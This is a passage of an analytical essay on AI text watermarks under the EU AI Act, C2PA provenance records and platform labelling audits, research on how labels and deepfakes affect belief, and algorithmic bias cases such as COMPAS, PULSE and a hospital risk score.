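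Anthropic went furthest, partly for an engineering reason. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company marks text to comply with the Act, and does so everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. The company may narrow the coverage later.

Mistral's marking went live on 2 December, the day of the second deadline. Anthropic's was already running on its new models, and by November *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly it picks words. Rijo reported on 6 October that OpenAI's marking would reach ChatGPT users in the EU "within weeks", but ordinary users still couldn't test in December whether it had, because OpenAI was opening its detector to researchers first.

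In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson, who had started the work, is "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Opening every company's detector would only partly help. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and each mark its output with a different key. A reader who wants to check one post would need a hundred detectors, and false flags would add up much faster than for the school with five. Again assuming independent errors, the chance that at least one detector would flag a human-written post is 63 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and about 10 percent even at 0.1 percent.

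### Which reasons had changed by 2026

A company that breaks the marking rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that large could outweigh almost any reason for delay, so OpenAI's decision to act after the law applied doesn't show which reason had held it back. Checking which reasons still existed when it acted can help narrow them down.

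The objection that people can evade watermarks still applied. Replacing a quarter of the words defeats OpenAI's detector most of the time. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that soon after Anthropic's announcement, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Brookings had argued in an earlier guide that a realistic aim was to make evasion harder, so that detectors could identify most AI text from popular models.

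The law does make one kind of evasion less common. In 2024 Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argued that a watermark would be ineffective and put its owner at a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another company's model. That depends on how many other companies mark their text, just as the value of an immobiliser depends on how many unprotected cars are left. Suppose students copy 1,000 essays and a detector finds half of the marked ones. If only one company marks its text, supplies 60 percent of the essays and loses half of the students it would have caught, teachers catch

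1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 150 essays.

If a law raises coverage to 90 percent and only a fifth of those students find an unmarked model, they catch

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 360 essays.

The shares are invented, but they show how a legal change can more than double what the same watermark achieves.

**Stigma** hadn't changed much either. Search Engine Journal describes a translator who uses Claude on someone else's article and ends up with marked text. A writer's exposure depends on how many words the model chooses. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and, as in the warm-or-cold example, each free choice matches the key 70 percent of the time. If Claude corrects 30 words, it adds about 6 matches beyond chance, and the z-score is 0.4, far too low to flag. If it translates the whole text and has a free choice at 250 positions, it adds about 50 matches, and the z-score is 3.2, above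 the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate.

So a fluent writer who asks for a grammar check is unlikely to be flagged, but someone who drafts in Portuguese and has Claude produce the English could well be. OpenAI was right to worry about non-native speakers. But the flag on the translated essay would be correct, as with the polished essay, so its author needs a school rule that allows translation.

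Watermarks are better than style-based detectors for non-native speakers who write without AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors that judge text by its style, and on average these wrongly flagged 61 percent of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. A watermark detector isn't especially likely to flag those writers if they didn't use AI. A company that withholds a watermark to protect non-native speakers may therefore leave them facing a worse test, since schools can still buy style-based detectors.

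**Losing users** is the reason that changed most. The users in OpenAI's survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark *and a rival didn't*. From August 2026 the law applied to rivals in the EU as well, and OpenAI limited its default marking to the EU.

That looks like good evidence for the commercial explanation, but by October both Google and Anthropic were marking text outside Europe, so OpenAI would not have been alone if it had marked ChatGPT's text everywhere. It may have feared losing users to the services that still don't mark text. Or it may have sincerely doubted the technology, which would also explain why it did no more than the law required.

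### Did the "social, not technical" argument cause the delay?

Some evidence suggests that social concerns contributed to the delay. OpenAI named stigma as a reason in 2024, and a spokesperson cited likely effects on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". In October 2026 OpenAI still wrote that "views about their benefits and responsible uses are still developing", a claim more about society than detection rates. The 69 percent of users who expected false accusations were also worried about what people would do with the tool.

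But these are worries about side effects. According to the "social, not technical" argument, students cheat because of how schools teach and test them, so a watermark is the wrong remedy. OpenAI did not give that as a reason. Its staff even discussed offering the detector to teachers, which would be odd if they thought detection was the wrong response to cheating.

The classifier is further evidence against the social explanation. OpenAI released it in January 2023 even though it wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, so the risk of false accusations did not stop the company then. Unlike the watermark, the classifier was also designed to detect text from other companies' models, so it gave students less reason to leave ChatGPT. But the classifier's failure may have made OpenAI more careful about accusations, and the concern it expressed in 2024 may have come from that experience.

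The order in which OpenAI marked its products supports its claim that it put images and audio first. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding signed records to images in 2024, put SynthID in images in May 2026 and in audio in July, and extended the work to text in October "to comply with the EU AI Act". Putting images and audio first could explain some of the delay, but it only weakly explains why OpenAI left a finished tool unused for three years.

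OpenAI probably delayed the watermark mainly because it feared losing users, a loss that looked pointless when the watermark was easy to evade. Stigma probably mattered less, and there is little sign that anyone at the company held the watermark back because the underlying problem was social. No public document shows how OpenAI weighed these reasons, so this is an inference from what it measured, what it said and when it acted.

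### The case against the mandate

Some critics think that text watermarks do more harm than good, in which case delaying them was no loss. Mike Masnick makes the best version of this case in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), published on Techdirt, the technology site he edits. He is concerned about people who use AI reasonably, for example to review a draft they wrote themselves, and has no sympathy for those who are upset because they can no longer cheat. He points to a scheme that rates the degree of AI use from one to five, whereas a watermark reduces every degree to "did this use AI at all". Many people are hostile to any use of AI, and Masnick expects them to use detectors to attack honest writers. He adds that the EU was responding to a fear of deepfakes that has mostly not come true.

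Masnick's objection to a binary mark is sound. Mistral, for example, says its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. The Code allows companies to report what share of a text AI produced and where the changes are, but doesn't require them to. Requiring this would answer part of Masnick's objection, though short passages may not carry enough signal for such detail.

His point about deepfakes fits the evidence on politics in 2024, but it is a weaker objection to the rule on text. Schools and publishers want to identify AI text for reasons unrelated to fake videos. The Commission also defends marking on principle, saying that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read, and that argument doesn't depend on proof that deepfakes swing elections.

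That defence has a problem that Ball calls "Machine-Only Transparency". A person who receives a marked message learns nothing from a signal that only a machine can read. Companies would have to give everyone a detector to satisfy a right to know, which would make it easier to harass people, as Masnick fears. Restricting detectors to experts would reduce the harassment but also remove most of the public benefit. Schools would still have the tool, and they can do a student more damage than a stranger online can. Better software would reduce the number of wrong flags, but people would still disagree about who should be able to check whose writing.

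Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, finds the rules inconsistent. Claude can mark an email that it only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor takes responsibility for it. The first point matters little in practice, because light proofreading rarely leaves enough signal to detect. The second is accurate, and follows from the Act's assumption that a responsible editor protects readers better than a label does. That assumption favors a social measure over a technical one.

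### Has anyone measured a benefit?

No one has yet published a measurement of the harm that text marking has prevented. The companies have reported detection rates and effects on quality, but no fall in cheating, fraud or fake reviews. The commercial cost is almost as uncertain. Techdirt links to a report that some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, but a few cancellations don't show whether close to 30 percent of users would cut back.

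Researchers can measure some of this because Anthropic is admitting schools to its detector gradually. They could compare schools that have access with similar ones still waiting, looking at the number of misconduct cases, the share that hold up after an oral examination, and the number of students whom the school accuses and later clears. For several weeks Anthropic was marking text worldwide while ChatGPT was not marking any, which is close to the situation in OpenAI's survey. Anthropic could also compare cancellations in those weeks with those in earlier months.

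### A test for saying that an argument stalled a fix

People who favour a safeguard often blame its absence on whichever argument they dislike. The blame is fair when four conditions hold, and OpenAI's watermark shows how hard those conditions are to meet.

1. **The measure existed in a usable form.** OpenAI's did from about mid-2023, if the Journal's sources were right that it only needed switching on.
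2. **Its performance was known.** OpenAI had test results, but outsiders had only the 99.9 percent figure and could not judge what the delay was costing.
3. **The people who decided gave the argument as a reason.** OpenAI cited stigma. It did not say that cheating is a social problem and that a watermark is therefore the wrong response.
4. **The outcome changed once the argument lost force.** The stigma objection was about as strong in October 2026 as in August 2024, and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

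The watermark meets neither the third nor the fourth condition, so the "social, not technical" argument did not stall it. The commercial explanation fits the fourth condition better, because OpenAI acted when its rivals came under the same rule. But OpenAI also faced fines under the law from that moment, and either change could have been enough to make it act. The evidence for the commercial explanation would be stronger if OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text by default in a country with no such law, soon after its remaining rivals there had done so.

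## Follow the fix to its users: provenance records and labels

OpenAI's images have carried signed provenance records since 2024, but many people who saw those images on social media never learned of the records because the platforms deleted or didn't display them. The "social, not technical" argument is stronger here than it was for text watermarks, because the records usually work and other companies decide whether anybody sees them.

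### How a signed record works

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how someone made or edited it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and people use the abbreviation for the standard too. A C2PA record, which companies often call Content Credentials, works like this:

1. The camera or AI tool writes a list of statements, such as which model made the image and when.
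2. It computes a hash of the image and of each statement. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the hashes with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to a company, such as OpenAI.
4. The record travels inside the file. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new record that refers to the old one, so the file builds up a history.
5. To check the file, software recomputes the hashes and compares the certificate with a list of trusted ones. If someone has changed the image without adding a record, the hashes no longer match.

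The signature makes a record hard to forge, but anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot is a new file without one. People may also assume that a valid record proves more than it does. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it depicts. If someone photographs a staged scene with a camera that signs its images, the record is valid but the picture is still misleading.

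Google's SynthID covers some cases in which the record goes missing. After a model makes an image, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a second can detect the change later. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. They designed the mark to survive everyday changes such as compression, though they say perfect security against attackers is impossible. The mark can carry a short code but not a file's whole history.

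A watermark detector also makes statistical errors, which a signature check practically never does. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million human-made images a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

OpenAI now uses both methods. When it adopted SynthID for images in May 2026, OpenAI explained that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove metadata, while a watermark is more durable but holds less information. Its public checking tool looks for both signals and draws no conclusion if it finds neither.

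### One video from generator to viewer

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's new video app, and confirmed that it carried a C2PA record (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight deleted the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in a description that viewers had to open and did not mention AI.

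A video like this one can lose its signal at six points.

| Stage | What should happen | How the signal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The AI tool signs a record and adds a watermark | Sora's version for software developers added neither a record nor a visible logo; people who run open models can leave out every mark |
| Saving and editing | Editing software adds to the record | A screen recording, a change of format or a free removal service drops it |
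| Upload | The platform looks for signals before it compresses the file | The platform looks in a different field, or doesn't look |
| Storage | The platform copies the record into the compressed version | The compressed version has no record |
| Display | A label appears on the video | The label is in a description that viewers have to open |
| Reposting | The record goes along with the copy | The next platform receives a file without one |

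If each of the six stages worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the signal would get through all six only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). A watermark helps with saving, storage and reposting only if the platform runs a detector for it.

Even the first stage was unreliable. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes one user's tests, which suggested that Sora downloads carried the C2PA record only when they lacked the visible logo. If so, cropping out the logo would have left a video with neither the logo nor the record.

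### What platforms do with marked files

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit at about the same time as the Post. It repeated the audit in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026) reports the widest test of AI tools so far.

| Audit | Uploads | Share that platforms labelled |
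|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61% |

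The audits used different tools and platforms, so the rise from 33 to 61 percent isn't a measured trend. Indicator's two audits are easier to compare, and every platform except Instagram improved between them.

Many of the failures in March came from mismatches between the metadata that AI generators wrote and the metadata that platforms could read. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Meta's generator recorded its use of AI in an ordinary photo-metadata field. OpenAI and Google put the same information in C2PA records but used different versions of the standard. Instagram apparently read the ordinary field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the press, recommends that AI tools write the information in both places.

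By September Instagram was labelling 14 of 17 test files, including ones from OpenAI and Google. It had probably started reading more kinds of provenance record, although the two audits used different files. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July and had labelled more than three billion videos by then. In September TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files in the test.

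Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their files again where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still identify their own companies' output. So a usable signal often survived on platforms that added no label.

The same team also searched for ordinary users' posts on topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump. Among 400 posts, they found 43 realistic fakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of them, or 33 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 20 to 48 percent. The 33 percent is lower than the rate in the upload test, perhaps because some creators removed the marks or used tools that don't add any. Platforms won't catch those videos by getting better at reading records.

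### Who gains from showing a label?

An AI company that signs its files can show regulators that it has done its part. A platform that displays the result has to build the software and deal with complaints about wrong labels. It may also see less activity, since some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found lower engagement with labelled posts. The benefit goes mostly to viewers. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will.

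This version of the "social, not technical" argument is sound because it is specific about which step fails, which companies control that step and why they neglect it. Provenance records only help if someone takes a further step, but that doesn't make them the wrong remedy, just as seat belts weren't the wrong remedy before laws required people to wear them.

A lack of agreement between companies is only part of the explanation, though. In its first audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, a problem each could have fixed without anyone else's cooperation. A better explanation is that labeling was a low priority, and a platform that gains little from labels has little reason to prioritize them.

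Instagram has changed the incentives for people who post. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos whose creators hadn't labelled them, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Until then, a creator might have lost some attention by adding a label and risked little by leaving it off. But Instagram can only penalise what it detects, so the rule will probably most affect creators who leave the marks identifying AI content in their files. It will also penalise some people who didn't use AI. They can ask for a review, an option that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) had found only at Pinterest and Vimeo.

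### The laws in California and China

Labelling rules in California and China cover platforms as well as AI companies. The EU's Article 50 doesn't cover platforms, but a separate law lists labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks. California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start and extended it to platforms and camera makers. China's rules all took effect on 1 September 2025.

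| Who has to act | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies (in China, all public AI services) | From 2 August 2026: hidden marks in images, video and audio, an optional visible mark and a free checking tool | Marks in metadata, plus visible labels on content that could confuse the public |
| Platforms | From 1 January 2027: detect provenance data, show users that it exists and avoid knowingly removing it | Check uploads and label them as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content |
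| Camera makers | From 1 January 2028: offer signed records on new devices | No duty |
| People who post | No duty | Declare AI content |

California's platform rule targets the deletion of provenance records, which the Post found on all eight platforms. The rule helps only if a video has a record to begin with, so a video from an open model that doesn't mark its output can still go up without a label. China's "suspected" category covers that gap by requiring platforms to act on signs of AI even when the metadata is missing, but it also puts more wrong labels on human work.

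California can fine an AI company $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Its platform rule doesn't take effect until January, so nobody has enforced it yet. The Chinese rules leave penalties to existing laws, so their effect depends on how strictly regulators apply them. Running an upload test like Rijsbosch's on Chinese platforms, and in California before and after January, would be an inexpensive way to find out what each law has achieved.

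### If the label appears, do people believe it?

Labels slightly lower belief in false posts. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real posts with misleading AI images. In the first experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

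The plain label works partly by making people suspicious of everything that carries it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, whether they were true or false, compared with 9.33 points for a label that marked a headline as false. The plain label therefore slightly penalizes someone who uses AI to illustrate an accurate story.

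A bigger concern is that labels may make people more likely to believe false posts that don't have one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 Americans and Europeans judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI or human-made images. Only some participants saw labels on the AI images. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without. When a false claim came with a human-made image, people in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe it. The coefficients in the study's statistical model imply that their accuracy was about three percentage points lower. Participants seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the post was true.

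That could turn a useful label into a harmful one where cheap fakes outnumber AI fakes by seven to one, as they did in the News Literacy Project's collection. At that ratio, a label that makes people 2.8 points better at rejecting the AI fake does net harm if it makes them more than 0.4 points worse at rejecting each cheap fake. The effect is probably weaker on a real feed, where labels are rarer than in the experiment and people can infer less from a missing one. Still, platforms should measure it before they treat more labels as progress. A label about the claim itself, such as a fact-check, doesn't depend on how someone made the picture.

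Some influence also remains when people know that a video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, then asked them to rate his guilt from −3 to +3. In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 after a warning that this specific video was a deepfake. People who couldn't hear the confession averaged −0.29, so the warning removed about 63 percent of the video's effect. The remaining 37 percent could be an overestimate, because the groups were small and some participants may have assumed that they were supposed to find him guilty in a fictional story.

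### Dismissing real footage as fake

Provenance records can also show that a recording is genuine. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone incriminated by a real recording can call it fake and perhaps escape the consequences. *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording of himself and another politician as AI-made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that investigators found the recording authentic. The public was mostly sceptical of his denial, and some commenters told him he wasn't important enough to fake. A denial can still be useful when few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a defendant at the International Criminal Court who calls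 a video fake may delay the trial and force both sides to pay for experts.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic on Americans who read about or watched real political scandals. Among those who read about a scandal, a politician's claim that the story was misinformation cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' Brookings article, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*. The claim made no significant difference among those who watched a video, the medium that had prompted the worry. In another experiment, a fact-check wiped out the politician's gain.

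Brookings adds that a newer study by the same researchers suggests false claims that a video is a deepfake could become more effective as people learn about the technology. Similarly, when Clark and Lewandowsky gave participants a general warning that deepfakes exist and then showed them the real version of the bribery video, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49.

Records from cameras should reduce the dividend for people who have them, and increase it for everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the dividend as the chance that a sensible viewer gives to a genuine recording being fake. In a simple version, let there be *g* genuine recordings and *f* fakes, and let cameras sign a share *c* of the genuine ones. If nobody can forge a signature, the dividend on a signed recording is zero. For an unsigned one it is

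f / (f + g(1 − c)).

Suppose there are 90 genuine recordings and 10 fakes. With no signing, a recording has a 10 percent chance of being fake. If cameras sign 80 percent of the genuine ones, 18 remain unsigned alongside the 10 fakes, so an unsigned recording has a 36 percent chance of being fake. If they sign 95 percent, that chance rises to 69 percent.

Few cameras sign anything today, so both effects are still small. The model also assumes that viewers understand what a record means. In an experiment with 595 people, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) found that an incomplete or invalid record sometimes led people to disbelieve honest media. If editing software drops part of a news photo's record, viewers could therefore trust the photo less than if it had no record.

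### When the record identifies the person filming

This penalty would affect both someone who films police violence on an old phone and someone who switches signing off because it is dangerous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a report on that danger by WITNESS, a human rights group that supports AI transparency rules. In the report's example, a documentary maker installs C2PA-enabled editing software and enters her name and email. By default, the software puts her account details in every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are organising and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

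WITNESS also worries that times, places and device numbers from many files could together reveal who made them, even if no single file does, and that checking a file can leave a trace of who looked at it. Another of its worries is that a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid record, without any change to the C2PA standard.

Several design changes would answer most of these objections:

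- **Leave identity out by default.** Software should ask at each export whether to include a name, and show what the file will contain.
- **Let people remove a statement and keep the rest.** The signature covers a hash of each statement, so software can delete the name without making the rest of the record invalid. It should add random data to each statement before hashing it, or someone could test a list of likely names against the hash.
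- **Make files hard to link.** Many devices can share a certificate, and a record can give the date and region without the minute and street.
- **Check files on the viewer's own device.** No server then learns who looked at what.

With these changes, the film-maker could prove that a real camera recorded the confrontation without revealing that the camera was hers. Her evidence would be somewhat weaker, because a court may want the exact time and place, so she should be able to keep a full copy and disclose it later.

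Only law can stop a government from demanding names, and California's act offers a partial model. It distinguishes data about the system that made a file from data that could identify the user, and it forbids AI companies from revealing the identifying data through their checking tools.

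## Separate value choices from correctable errors: algorithmic bias

People who disagree about whether to use a watermark can still agree on its error rate, but with algorithmic bias they often can't agree on what counts as an error. The term covers software that works less well for one group than for another, or that gives one group worse outcomes. For example, a face recognition system may produce more false matches for Black women than for white men, or a court's risk score may label more Black defendants than white ones as dangerous. Some of these differences are mistakes that people with different politics would want to fix. Others follow from a choice between goals, which people would still have to make even with better software.

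### Repair the system or refuse it

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a debate between "bias-fixers", who want to repair biased systems, and "bias-blockers", who think AI should not be used for some high-stakes decisions. Most big technology companies were bias-fixers.

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) made an influential case for the other side in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that researchers had adopted fairness as a mathematical objective and that ethics, law and the media had followed them. "Bias is a social problem", they wrote, and trying to solve it through automation is "always going to be inadequate". They added that success can also do harm. If a face recognition system works badly for women of colour, engineers who collect more of those women's photographs are helping to build a better surveillance tool.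 Powles and Nissenbaum wanted people to ask whether anyone should build these systems, and who decides. They also wanted accountability bodies outside the companies that could stop a system altogether.

The claim about inadequacy is the weakest of these. It is true if it means that no software update will end racism, but a particular program can still have a fault that somebody can repair. The point about surveillance is much stronger because it holds even if the repair works.

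*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) made the criticism more useful to engineers by describing five "traps". All five come from treating fairness as a property of the software when it belongs to the whole system of software, people and institutions.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Testing the software but not the people who act on its output | Judges follow a risk score for some defendants and ignore it for others |
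| Portability | Reusing a system where its assumptions don't hold | A developer takes a definition of fairness from hiring and applies it to bail |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | The law asks why an employer fired someone, while the formula only counts firings |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change once the software arrives | Judges who see risk scores give more weight to danger and less to rehabilitation |
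| Solutionism | Never asking whether to build the system | Designers refine a prediction of who will miss a court date without asking whether it mainly identifies the poor |

An invented case shows how the framing trap works. A risk score flags 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so it passes a test for equal treatment. If judges detain everyone flagged in one group but only two thirds of those flagged in the other, they detain 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 20 in the second. The designers correctly guaranteed equal rates of flagging, but the outcome that mattered was detention.

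The framing, portability and ripple effect traps are reasons to test a system where people use it, and to include those people in the testing. This is ordinary engineering advice, though expensive to follow. The formalism and solutionism traps raise questions that testing can't answer, but even there Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematics. They suggest asking which group's problem each definition of fairness solves, and they call most papers in their field excellent on their own terms.

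### LeCun, Gebru and the blurred photograph

In June 2020 somebody gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a research program that generates a sharp face to fit a low-resolution one. It produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE's training photographs were mainly of white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

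The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published a detailed account of the argument. LeCun answered that he had never said data was the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features designers choose, the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data was the main cause in modern systems, because they learn their own features. Other researchers objected that this understated designers' responsibility. Gebru ended the exchange, and much of the remaining dispute was about whether LeCun had lectured an expert on her own subject.

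LeCun was largely right that unbalanced data caused PULSE to depict Obama as white. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the program's creators also blamed the data. After they trained it on more diverse photographs, it got race right 79 to 90 percent of the time.

Balanced data isn't always enough, though. Suppose that 70 percent of the faces that fit a blurred image are light-skinned and 30 percent are dark-skinned, as in the population. A program that produces the most likely face will produce a light-skinned one every time. The data is accurate, but the designer's rule for choosing an output has removed dark-skinned faces completely.

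Gebru was making a broader point about what systems like PULSE do to people. Last Week in AI quotes her tutorial: "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." If a police force used PULSE to sharpen security footage, officers would be looking for a person whose face the program had invented. Innocent people could be arrested even if the program got everyone's skin colour right. LeCun's explanation of one output could also be correct, but retraining the model could fix only the problem he described.

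### Why two kinds of fairness can conflict

The best-known dispute about a value choice concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

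Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

All four quantities describe a single group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
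- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score labels high-risk.

Northpointe defended equal positive predictive value (PPV), while ProPublica wanted equal error rates. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (p = 0.5) | 300 (p = 0.3) |
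| Reoffenders with a high-risk label (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels (two for every three right ones) | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

An innocent person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label. As long as PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, retraining the model, moving the threshold or removing race from its inputs can't close that gap, because *p* is the only term on the right-hand side that differs between the groups.

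A developer can close the gap in false positive rates by letting either PPV or FNR differ between the groups. If Group A's false positive rate falls to 17 percent and its FNR stays at 40 percent, high-risk labels will be right 78 percent of the time in Group A and 60 percent in Group B, so the same label will imply a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. If PPV stays equal instead, the score will miss 74 percent of the reoffenders in Group A. Someone has to decide which of these disparities is least unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

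In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a risk score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Despite the theorem, engineers can do a lot to reduce the conflict by making the score more accurate. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the two groups would be 10 and 4 percent, so the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to about 6.

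The base rates may also be wrong, because courts know only about the offences that police detect. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 90 percent of them in one group and 60 percent in the other, the recorded base rates will be 45 and 30 percent. A developer who works only from those records can't tell that the groups reoffend at the same rate.

The harm from an error also depends on what the court does with a high-risk label. If the label leads to jail, a false positive takes away an innocent person's freedom. If it leads to help with housing or addiction, the people treated unfairly may be those the score fails to flag. A court can therefore reduce the harm of an unequal error rate by changing how it responds to the label, without changing the score.

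### A hospital score that predicted the wrong thing

A widely used American healthcare algorithm had a fault that was much easier to agree on. Hospitals used the software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for a programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

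The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It predicted cost quite well, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

To test the remedy, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data and changed only what the models predicted.

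| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

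The cause was thoroughly social, and the remedy was to change what the software predicted. Doctors already reviewed many of the scores before enrolling patients, but this social safeguard did little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the sickest among them, 26.9 percent.

This was a correctable error because the software failed at its stated purpose of finding patients with complex health needs. Conservatives and progressives who disagree about healthcare policy could still accept the correction. But choosing what to predict still involved values. A hospital that openly wanted to save money could have defended predicting avoidable cost, and counting chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one.

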